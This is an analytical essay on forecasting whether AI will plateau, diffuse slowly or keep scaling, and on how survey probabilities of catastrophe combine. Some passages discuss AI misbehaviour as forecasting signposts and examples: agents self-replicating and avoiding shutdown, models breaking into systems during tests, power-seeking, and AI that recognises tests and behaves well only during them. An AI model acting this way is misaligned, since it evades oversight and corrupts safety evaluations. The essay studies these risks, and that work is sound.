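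The report changed other minds too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He also lists many people who remain sceptical.

Forecasters have good reasons to update less than Lifland and colleagues did. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November had less than a 4% chance. A measurement that surprising should make it more likely both that the model is wrong and that the measurement is too high. METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. One explanation METR offered was that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was.

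Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because several of the methods rely on the same report or on what Anthropic says about its own staff.

### Seven signposts

The table compares what each future implies by 2028–2030 with the latest reading. Most of the predictions are inferred from the definitions of the three futures, because few people have published forecasts in this form. "Plateau" here means a plateau that begins before 2028.

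| Signpost | Plateau | Slow diffusion | Continued scaling | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | Stays at days | Weeks or months, mainly on work that is easy to check | Months or years, including messy work | Over 16 hours in May 2026, with no sign of levelling off by November |
| Open-ended research by AI | Reviewers still reject it | Good papers when people choose the questions | AI chooses and finishes projects as well as leading researchers | Reviewers rejected both papers in a July 2026 test |
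| Speed of AI research in laboratories | Falls back to the old pace | A few times faster, then limited by experiments and human judgement | Rises with each new model | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic |
| Capital spending on AI | Falls sharply | Levels off as revenue growth slows | 3–5% of world output | Almost 1% of world output |
| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Levels off | 10–25% | Most office work | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
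| Productivity growth | Close to its recent trend | Up to about one percentage point higher | Several points higher by 2030 | Only a modest contribution from AI |
| Serious incidents | Familiar kinds of misuse and failure | More of them, mostly contained | AI that acts for weeks outside anyone's control | Models from four companies broke into real systems during tests |

The time horizon is the best-known sign and the strongest evidence against a plateau, but it is becoming harder to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. With errors that large, AI could stop improving for some months before anyone could be sure of it from this measure.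 METR's longer tasks should help, although Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and only two or three times shorter than on METR's for tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google, which are for 80% success, make horizons on company work more than 30 times shorter than on METR's tasks.

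Growth in that gap may matter more than its size. The partial plateau described earlier is probably happening if horizons on easy-to-check work keep doubling while those on companies' messy internal work stay the same, but probably not if both keep rising. Redwood Research, unlike Naam, sees no rapid growth in the gap on internal work. AI companies could help settle this by publishing the lengths of the tasks their models complete, measured the same way each time.

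The AI Futures Project has been looking for better signposts for a similar reason. Nobody knows what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, and it might be that no finite horizon is enough. The group now gives more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. It assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was two, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be about 20 when AI could replace the programmers. On those estimates, the excess would grow from one to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and reach that level in spring 2028.

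This gives a fairly sharp test. On Kokotajlo's figures, programmers at these companies should be working about ten times as fast with AI as without it by the end of 2027. In a plateau, this uplift would stay near two or three. But the test requires measuring uplift properly, and existing measurements vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of four in a spring survey, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The staff survey's estimate is probably too high.

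Changes in capital spending and incidents need more careful interpretation. Spending could collapse because of a financial panic while the models were still getting better, so a fall is weaker evidence than it seems. Incidents would become more common in all three futures as more people used agents, so the kind of incident is more informative than the number. A hundred agents that each broke one rule during a test would be compatible with any of the futures, but a single agent that copied itself to outside machines and kept itself running for a month would be hard to reconcile with a plateau at today's level.

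### An illustrative update

The numbers below are invented to show the method. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% weight on a plateau, 40% on slow diffusion and 30% on continued scaling. Suppose also that by the end of 2028, AI can complete software tasks that take a person more than a month, but national productivity is still growing at its old rate.

| | Plateau | Slow diffusion | Continued scaling |
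|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance of long time horizons | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Weight after long time horizons | 2% | 53% | 45% |
| Chance of flat productivity | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight after both | 3% | 66% | 31% |

The forecaster gets the new weights in the third row by multiplying each starting weight by the chance below it, which gives 0.015, 0.32 and 0.27, and then dividing each product by their total, 0.605. The last row comes from the same calculation, using the new weights and the chances of flat productivity.

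Long time horizons almost rule out a plateau, because they are 18 times as likely under continued scaling as under one. They are only 1.1 times as likely under continued scaling as under slow diffusion, so they hardly help to tell those two apart, which is why years of impressive models have persuaded so few people who expect slow diffusion. Their view allows for such models, and in their 2025 restatement of it, Narayanan and Kapoor say it would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

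Flat productivity is only moderate evidence for slow diffusion over continued scaling. It is 1.8 times as likely under slow diffusion, which lowers the weight on continued scaling from 45% to 31%, close to its starting weight of 30%. Together, the two pieces of evidence have moved nearly all the weight from the plateau to slow diffusion.

Productivity growth would be a much better sign if forecasters could wait longer. It could well stay flat until 2028 even if AI goes on to transform the economy in the early 2030s, but that transformation would be very hard to reconcile with growth that was still flat in 2040. Forecasters worried about continued scaling can't safely wait for that evidence, because dangerous systems might appear in a few laboratories before they affect national statistics.

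Evidence from inside the leading AI companies arrives earlier. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI had also made research at these companies five times as fast as it was in 2024, and that the chance of this was 1% in a plateau, 15% under slow diffusion and 60% under continued scaling. The probability of continued scaling would then rise from 31% to about 65%. Without the speedup, it would fall to about 17%. Because this measurement can move the forecast so far in either direction, it is more useful than another test score, even though outsiders can't easily check it.

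The chances in the table are judgements, and people who favour a future can choose numbers that weaken the evidence against it. The calculation cannot correct for this, but forecasters can reduce the temptation to adjust their numbers afterwards by publishing them before the events. The calculation also treats the signs as independent within each future, which is only roughly true. If AI could do month-long tasks cheaply and reliably, the chance of flat productivity under continued scaling would fall below the 0.5 in the table.

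### What both sides expect before 2029

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, supporters of *AI 2027* and of the normal-technology view tried to find something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't. The joint statement that Kapoor and others published that November lists 11 points of agreement.

The main dividing line between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor is *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, but not if strong AGI arrived within a decade. The *AI 2027* side thought it more likely than not that strong AGI would arrive in that time, once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected any route to strong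 AGI to depend on feedback from the real world, which would keep progress gradual.

They agreed on several predictions that might look like points for one side:

- AI might outperform experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unreliable at everyday jobs, such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the world at the start of that year would look much as it did in 2025.
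- AI would eventually matter at least as much as the internet.

A forecaster should change their estimate very little when a model beats experts on a hard exam or an agent books the wrong flight. Both camps expected such events, so they are weak evidence for one camp over the other.

Both camps also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share people's values, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that outsiders should audit the leading developers. They thought a secret attempt to have AI rapidly improve itself would be dangerous. These agreements show that some precautions make sense before anyone knows whether AI will plateau, spread slowly or keep scaling, though they don't help to tell which is happening.

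Parts of the statement already look dated. Both sides expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of 2029, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 make that look too cautious. More importantly, the *AI 2027* side no longer expects the world to stay ordinary until 2029. In November 2025 their medians for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

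The two sides now have the near-term disagreement that the workshop couldn't find. If a company can replace its human researchers with AI by the end of 2027, and capabilities then rise much faster, that will be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. Its proponents accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, building better versions of itself. If people still choose the research questions and limit the pace of research in 2029, the estimates in *AI 2027* should come down a good deal. A deliberate slowdown would spoil this test, because Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no slowdown.

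The result could also fall in between. AI might do 90% of the work in AI research while people supplied the remaining judgement, making progress three times faster but not causing it to accelerate further. Both camps could claim some support from that. The joint statement ends by calling for measures that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and its authors said they were working on some.

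### Questions that would change estimates of risk

Knowing which of these futures is happening doesn't settle how dangerous it is. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure which events by 2030 would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it were. A question's *value of information* is how much learning the answer would change one person's beliefs on average, and its *value of discrimination* is how much it would change the disagreement between two people on average.

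The answer to some questions would not change a particular person's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data behind the study, includes a sceptic with the alias Eve, who considered whether, before 2030, AI would be used in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether it happened or not. By Eve's own estimates, then, such an attack would not be evidence that Eve was wrong about the risk.

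At least half of the participants in each group had a more useful question than that. Rosenberg and colleagues describe what a typical one would look like:

| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if the answer is yes | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Estimate if the answer is no | 29.7% | 0.4% |

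These questions were only about 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. The most informative questions also usually differed between the two groups. For the concerned participants, they were about *alignment*, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. So even bad news about alignment would give most sceptics little reason to change their minds.

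The best shared question was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see these abilities in a real system, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

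The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence on this question but don't settle it, because getting into a company's systems during a test is easier than surviving outside a test while people try to shut the AI down. METR has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved and worked together in the Hugging Face incident.

The small figure is less surprising because a person's present estimate should already be the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Someone who expects an answer that would prove them wrong should already have changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore thinks that when people disagree this much, there is probably no single question that they would expect to bring their estimates together.

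Several questions together might close more of the gap than one. If ten questions each independently closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40%. But real questions overlap. If AI seeks power, for example, it is also more likely that AI can write and deploy other AI, so learning the second fact after the first would add less. The study didn't measure how the answers were related, so nobody knows how far all the questions together would move either group.

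Questions about near-term economic effects, and many about AI's capabilities, turned out to have little bearing on the sceptics' estimates of catastrophe. Most of the signposts in the table above are of these kinds, though they can still change how much weight a forecaster gives to each future. The sceptics in this study already expected powerful AI by 2100. Their low estimates rested mainly on their views of how AI would behave, how hard it is to kill people and how society would respond, and evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner left those reasons in place.

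One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would suggest that something surprising had happened. One forecaster can reasonably use this signal, but a whole group can't rely on it, because somebody has to respond to the events first.

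## How the probabilities combine

A forecaster who has given each future a world weight, and estimated the conditional risk within it, can combine them into one estimate with the *law of total probability*:

P(catastrophe) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w₁ is the weight on the first future, r₁ is the risk of catastrophe in it, and so on for all n futures. The overall estimate is an average of the conditional risks, weighted by how likely each future is. If a forecaster publishes an overall estimate and the weight on one future, readers can often calculate the highest conditional risk the forecaster could be assuming for that future.

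### Counting each future once

The weights have to add up to 100%, so the futures must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen. But the benign futures overlap. For example, AI might spread slowly until 2040 and then plateau under a treaty that limits training. A forecaster who counted this future as a plateau, as slow diffusion and as a governed slowdown would count its probability three times.

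One remedy is to check the futures in a fixed order and stop at the first that applies. If AI stays below the dangerous level until 2100 without anyone holding it back, the future is a plateau. If governments or companies hold it back for most of the century, it is a governed slowdown. If neither applies and AI's effects take decades to spread, it is slow diffusion. Anything left is continued scaling, which the forecaster can divide according to whether AI stays a tool. Muddling through doesn't need its own row, because it is a reason to expect less risk within the other futures.

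The numbers below are invented:

| Future | World weight | Conditional risk | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015 |
| Governed slowdown | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Slow diffusion | 55% | 0.5% | 0.275 |
| Continued scaling, AI stays a tool | 8% | 2% | 0.16 |
| Continued scaling, AI pursues its own goals | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.7 |

This forecaster thinks slow diffusion is the most likely future and puts the risk of catastrophe in it at 0.5%, but the overall risk is 1.7%. About 70% of that overall risk comes from a future given only a 12% probability. Forecasters can easily make the mistake of reporting only the risk in the future they expect, which here would be less than a third of the overall risk.

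Arguments about the safety of the most likely future can also matter less than they seem to. If the forecaster became certain that slow diffusion was perfectly safe, the total probability of catastrophe would fall only to 1.4%. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the last future to slow diffusion would cut the total to 0.75%.

### The least the total can be

No term in the sum can be negative, so the total can't be smaller than any one of its terms. For any future with weight w and conditional risk r:

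P(catastrophe) ≥ w × r, so r ≤ P(catastrophe) / w

Economists gave, on average, a 14% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A forecaster who accepts that figure and puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't put the risk under rapid progress above 0.1 / 14, or about 0.7%, even if every other future is perfectly safe. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks put the risk in a similar scenario at 10%. With a weight of 14%, that scenario alone would contribute 1.4 percentage points to the overall risk, fourteen times the forecaster's whole estimate.

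The table gives the highest conditional risk that is consistent with various weights and totals:

| Weight on the dangerous future | Total of 0.1% | Total of 1% | Total of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| 14% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 40% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.13% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Many low estimates pass this test easily. The superforecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress an average probability of 12.6%. Someone who combined that with the 2022 tournament's 0.38% for extinction could put the risk of extinction under rapid progress as high as 3%. An overall estimate of 0.1% or less is much harder to defend, and it gets harder as rapid progress looks more likely. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' sample gave the rapid scenario 10%, while the median economist on the institute's standing panel gave it 20% in February 2026. The samples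 differ, so the higher figure may not reflect a change of mind. But anyone who moved from 10% to 20% and kept a total of 0.1% would have to lower the maximum risk they could assign under rapid progress from 1% to 0.5%.

All these weights concern progress by 2030. Rapid progress could also begin in 2035 or 2060, so its weight in an estimate to 2100 is probably larger, which would make the limit on conditional risk lower.

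### The tournament's follow-up survey

After the 2022 tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that included the figures needed for this calculation. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports their median chance of AGI by 2070 as 13%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much. Another of Hadshar's summaries gives the risks of extinction. The overall risks come from the tournament and cover only the people who also answered the survey, so the superforecasters' figure is 0.225% here rather than 0.38%.

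| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Overall risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| *Implied* contribution of AGI by 2070 | 0.13 points | 1.2 points |
| *Implied* risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

The last two rows follow from the others. For the superforecasters, a 1% risk in 13% of futures contributes 0.13 percentage points to the total risk. That leaves 0.095 points for the other 87% of futures, where the risk is therefore about 0.11%.

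If a superforecaster with these views became 80% sure of AGI by 2070, their estimate would rise to 0.82%. If they kept 13% for AGI but accepted the experts' 6% for the risk that follows, it would rise to 0.88%. Either change alone roughly quadruples the estimate but leaves it below 1%. Both together raise it to 4.8%, about 21 times the original figure. A forecaster can therefore give a low estimate while accepting either that AGI is likely by 2070 or that it would be as dangerous as the experts think, but not both.

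The 0.82% is probably too low for someone who now expects AGI soon. It is based on the risk staying at 1% when the chance of AGI rises, but AGI in 2035 would leave twice as many years for a disaster before 2100 as AGI in 2068.

The same figures help to explain why the experts' overall estimate was nine times the superforecasters'. Replacing the superforecasters' 13% probability of AGI by 2070 with the experts' 20% raises the superforecasters' overall estimate only from 0.225% to 0.29%. If instead their 1% risk given AGI by 2070 is replaced with the experts' 6%, the estimate rises to 0.88%. Replacing only their 0.11% risk without AGI by 2070 with the experts' 1% raises it to 1.0%. Very little of the gap came from disagreement about whether AGI would arrive by 2070. The largest part concerned futures in which it didn't, which include both AGI in the last three decades of the century and AI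 that kills people without being AGI, two cases the survey did not separate.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed mainly about AI's effects. That disagreement accounted for 16% of the variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

### Why these calculations are rough

The survey figures are medians, and medians don't have to obey the equation even if every forecaster does. Here are three imaginary forecasters who see no risk without AGI:

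| | Chance of AGI | Risk if AGI arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Ben | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Multiplying the median chance of AGI by the median risk gives 0.4%, less than half of the median total. The published figures don't show which superforecasters paired a high chance of AGI with a low risk, so the 0.13 points and 0.11% describe a hypothetical superforecaster who held the median view on every question.

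Median estimates for separate risks don't reliably add up to the median estimate for the total risk. The tournament's superforecasters gave separate estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, natural diseases, and causes unrelated to people. Those medians add up to about 0.47%, but the median was 1% when the organisers asked directly about extinction from any cause.

The questions also differed. The tournament had specified extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up survey asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction, without naming a cause. The superforecasters answered 1%, the same probability they had given in the tournament for extinction from all causes combined. It seems unlikely that they thought AGI would add nothing to the danger, so many probably assumed that the follow-up question was only about AI. If some took it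 literally and included other causes, the contribution of AGI is smaller than 0.13 points.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least an even chance, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Their median forecasts were a 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100, and a 3.8% chance that this would happen by 2070, but an event can't be more likely to happen by the earlier date. If the same people had all answered both questions consistently, the medians would also have been consistent, so the use of medians can't explain this contradiction.

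The survey's 13% also fits poorly with a forecast from the tournament. The median superforecaster there gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed, and a 75% chance that he would say so by 2100. A straight line between those points gives about 42% by 2070. With a 1% risk after AGI, that would contribute 0.42 percentage points, nearly twice the superforecasters' overall estimate. The survey's definition of AGI was probably stricter than Bostrom's judgement would be. But people had taken more care over the tournament forecasts, which they discussed in teams and were scored on, while the follow-up survey offered no reward for accuracy.

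### When doubt about AI's arrival can't explain the estimate

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If they became certain that powerful AI would arrive, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to at most about 0.13% (0.12 divided by 0.9), so their low estimate can't rest on AI failing to arrive. These figures are also medians, but the possible increase is so small that the usual caveats hardly matter.

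The sceptics' low estimate could rest partly on AI arriving late. Powerful AI that appeared in 2098 would count towards the 90% but would have little time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. If half of that 90% probability fell on arrivals too late to matter, the upper limit on the risk from earlier arrivals would double to 0.27%. But late arrival can't fully explain the low estimate unless the sceptics thought early arrival extremely unlikely. The risk after an early arrival could be as high as 10% only if the probability of early arrival were no more than 1.2%.

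The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains more. The sceptics gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which means a chance of at most 1.1% if powerful AI is developed. Even by this looser measure, they had to be about 99% sure that AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant work would not kill most people this century.

### Risk that falls after 2100

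A forecaster who expects the danger to come later can give a lower estimate for 2100 without believing that AI is any safer. The follow-up survey also included a question about extinction by 2200. Assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts put it at 6% and 7%.

The superforecasters therefore placed two-thirds of their estimated risk in the 22nd century, compared with one-seventh for the experts. If AGI arrived around 2050, the superforecasters' risk would be roughly 0.02 percentage points a year both before and after 2100, while the experts' would be 0.12 points before 2100 and 0.01 afterwards. Apparently the experts expected the danger to be greatest soon after AGI arrived, while the superforecasters expected a smaller danger that persisted.

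The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study also placed most of the danger after 2100. An estimate of the risk by 2100 is appropriate when the question is about that period, but misleading when readers take it for the total risk from building AGI.

Delay may only postpone a catastrophe, but it can also reduce the risk if people use the time well. Asking forecasters for the probability of catastrophe by 2100 and by 2200 would help show which effect they expect from a ten-year plateau. If they think the plateau would lower the first probability but not the second, they expect it only to postpone the danger. If they think it would lower both by a similar amount, they expect people to be better prepared when the dangerous systems arrive.

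### Safeguards that fail together

Forecasters often estimate conditional risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose figures Hadshar quotes, gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and understand its situation would become feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build and deploy it. He gave a 40% chance that it would be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that sometimes do, and a 65% chance that some deployed systems would seek power and do enormous damage. The product of these four probabilities is about 14%. Further steps brought his estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5%.

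This multiplication works because each percentage is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A forecaster who estimates each step without that assumption will usually get a combined probability that is too low, because the conditions that lead to one step often make the next more likely.

The chance that all safeguards fail together can depend heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose that safety training, monitoring and emergency shutdown each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI can recognise tests and behave well only during them, in which case each safeguard fails 90% of the time. If each safeguard fails about 6% of the time otherwise, its overall failure rate is still 10%, but all three fail together 3.7% of the time, 37 times as often as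 under independence.

Some failures might make others less likely. A frightening accident that defeated one safeguard could lead companies to strengthen the rest, which is what people who expect the world to muddle through hope will happen. The calculation has to include this effect as well as the chance that one failure makes others more likely. Nobody has good data on either, which is a reason to distrust any very small number that comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of many separate safeguards.

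The benign futures are linked in the same way. A forecaster might give a plateau, slow diffusion and a governed slowdown an 80% chance each, and multiply the three 20% chances of failure to get 0.8%. But AI that could do research without people would rule out an early plateau, speed up AI's spread and leave governments less time to act, so the chance that all three fail would be well above 0.8%.

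Links of this kind also make it hard to tell how a future affects the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a conditional forecast isn't a causal one. If voters elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, the economy may be bad after the election without the Democrats having caused it. Forecasts about a slowdown could mislead in the same way. Suppose dangerous and fairly safe kinds of AI are equally likely, and that a slowdown halves the risk from 20% to 10% for the dangerous kind and from 2% to 1% for the safer kind. Suppose also that frightened governments slow down 80% of the time when AI is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safer. The average risk is then 9% in futures with a slowdown and 5.3% in futures without one, so the slowdown looks harmful even though it halves the risk for both kinds of AI.

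A forecaster can avoid the mistake by dividing futures further, in this case by how dangerous the AI is. Alexander notes that this quickly produces too many branches for people to handle but might suit AI forecasters, which now match the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year ago, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

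### Averaging people who disagree

Readers who don't know which forecasters to believe can use the law of total probability to average the forecasts, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be right. Someone who thought the 2023 sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned group (20%) equally likely to be right would put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 10%. A reader whose overall estimate was 1% or less could give the concerned group no more than a 4.4% chance of being right.

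That is a demanding condition, but other ways of averaging give much lower figures. The geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. A median can be lower still. If six people out of eleven say 0.1%, the median is 0.1% whether the other five say 1% or 50%.

Medians are useful because a few careless or extreme answers don't affect them. Karger and colleagues, who use medians for their main results, cite evidence that they may be more accurate than averages of forecasters' whole probability distributions, and that such averages can be poorly calibrated even when each forecaster is well calibrated. But nobody can test these methods on a catastrophe that has never happened, and a median hides the disagreement that a cautious reader most needs to know about. A low median shows that at least half of the group gave low estimates, but a reader who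 is unsure whether the rest are wrong would need more than that to justify a low estimate.

Readers should calculate each person's total before averaging, whichever average they prefer. Averaging the columns for Ana, Ben and Carla first gives a 35% chance of AGI and a 7.5% risk if it arrives, which multiply to 2.6%. The average of their totals is 0.9%.

### Is a panel's vote a probability?

These methods all need real probabilities, and one widely quoted figure may not be one. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. That percentage is different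 from the probability of the scenario, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much the answers could differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will wrongly say it did. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If the question asks for the share of panellists who will say "rapid", the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If that share would be 90% with rapid progress and 20% without it, the best answer would be 36% under a rule based on squared errors, which the institute used, but 20% under one based on absolute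 errors.

A co-author defended the question in the comments under Bouchard's post, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Ezra Karger added that asking about other experts' judgements helps separate a stubborn person's opinion from what the panel will conclude. The institute nevertheless corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

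The critics are right that the 23% can't go straight into the equation, because its meaning depends on how respondents expected the panel to vote. If they expected 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it was true and 20% when it was false, a forecast share of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. With 95% and 5%, it implies 20%. If they expected a cautious panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" when it was true and 5% when it was false, it implies 33%. At least one superforecaster also admitted to misreading the question, so some of the answers may be ordinary probabilities. titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute can score.

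Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, and that respondents had no option for stagnation. The report author who had defended the question replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too. That is a reasonable way to keep a survey short, but the share for "slow" then combines a plateau with steady improvement, so it can't be used to weight a plateau separately.

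The economists' 14% comes from a different survey and is easier to defend. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, and checked that each person's answers added up to 100%. In a summary, they describe the 14% as the chance that progress will most closely match the rapid scenario, but strictly it is a forecast of the panel's verdict, so titotal's point about mistaken panels still applies. If economists thought the panel would choose the rapid scenario 90% of the time when progress was rapid and 5% of the time when it was not, their 14% would imply about an 11% chance of rapid progress. A forecaster with an overall estimate of 0.1% could then put the risk under rapid progress at up to 0.9% instead of 0.7%.
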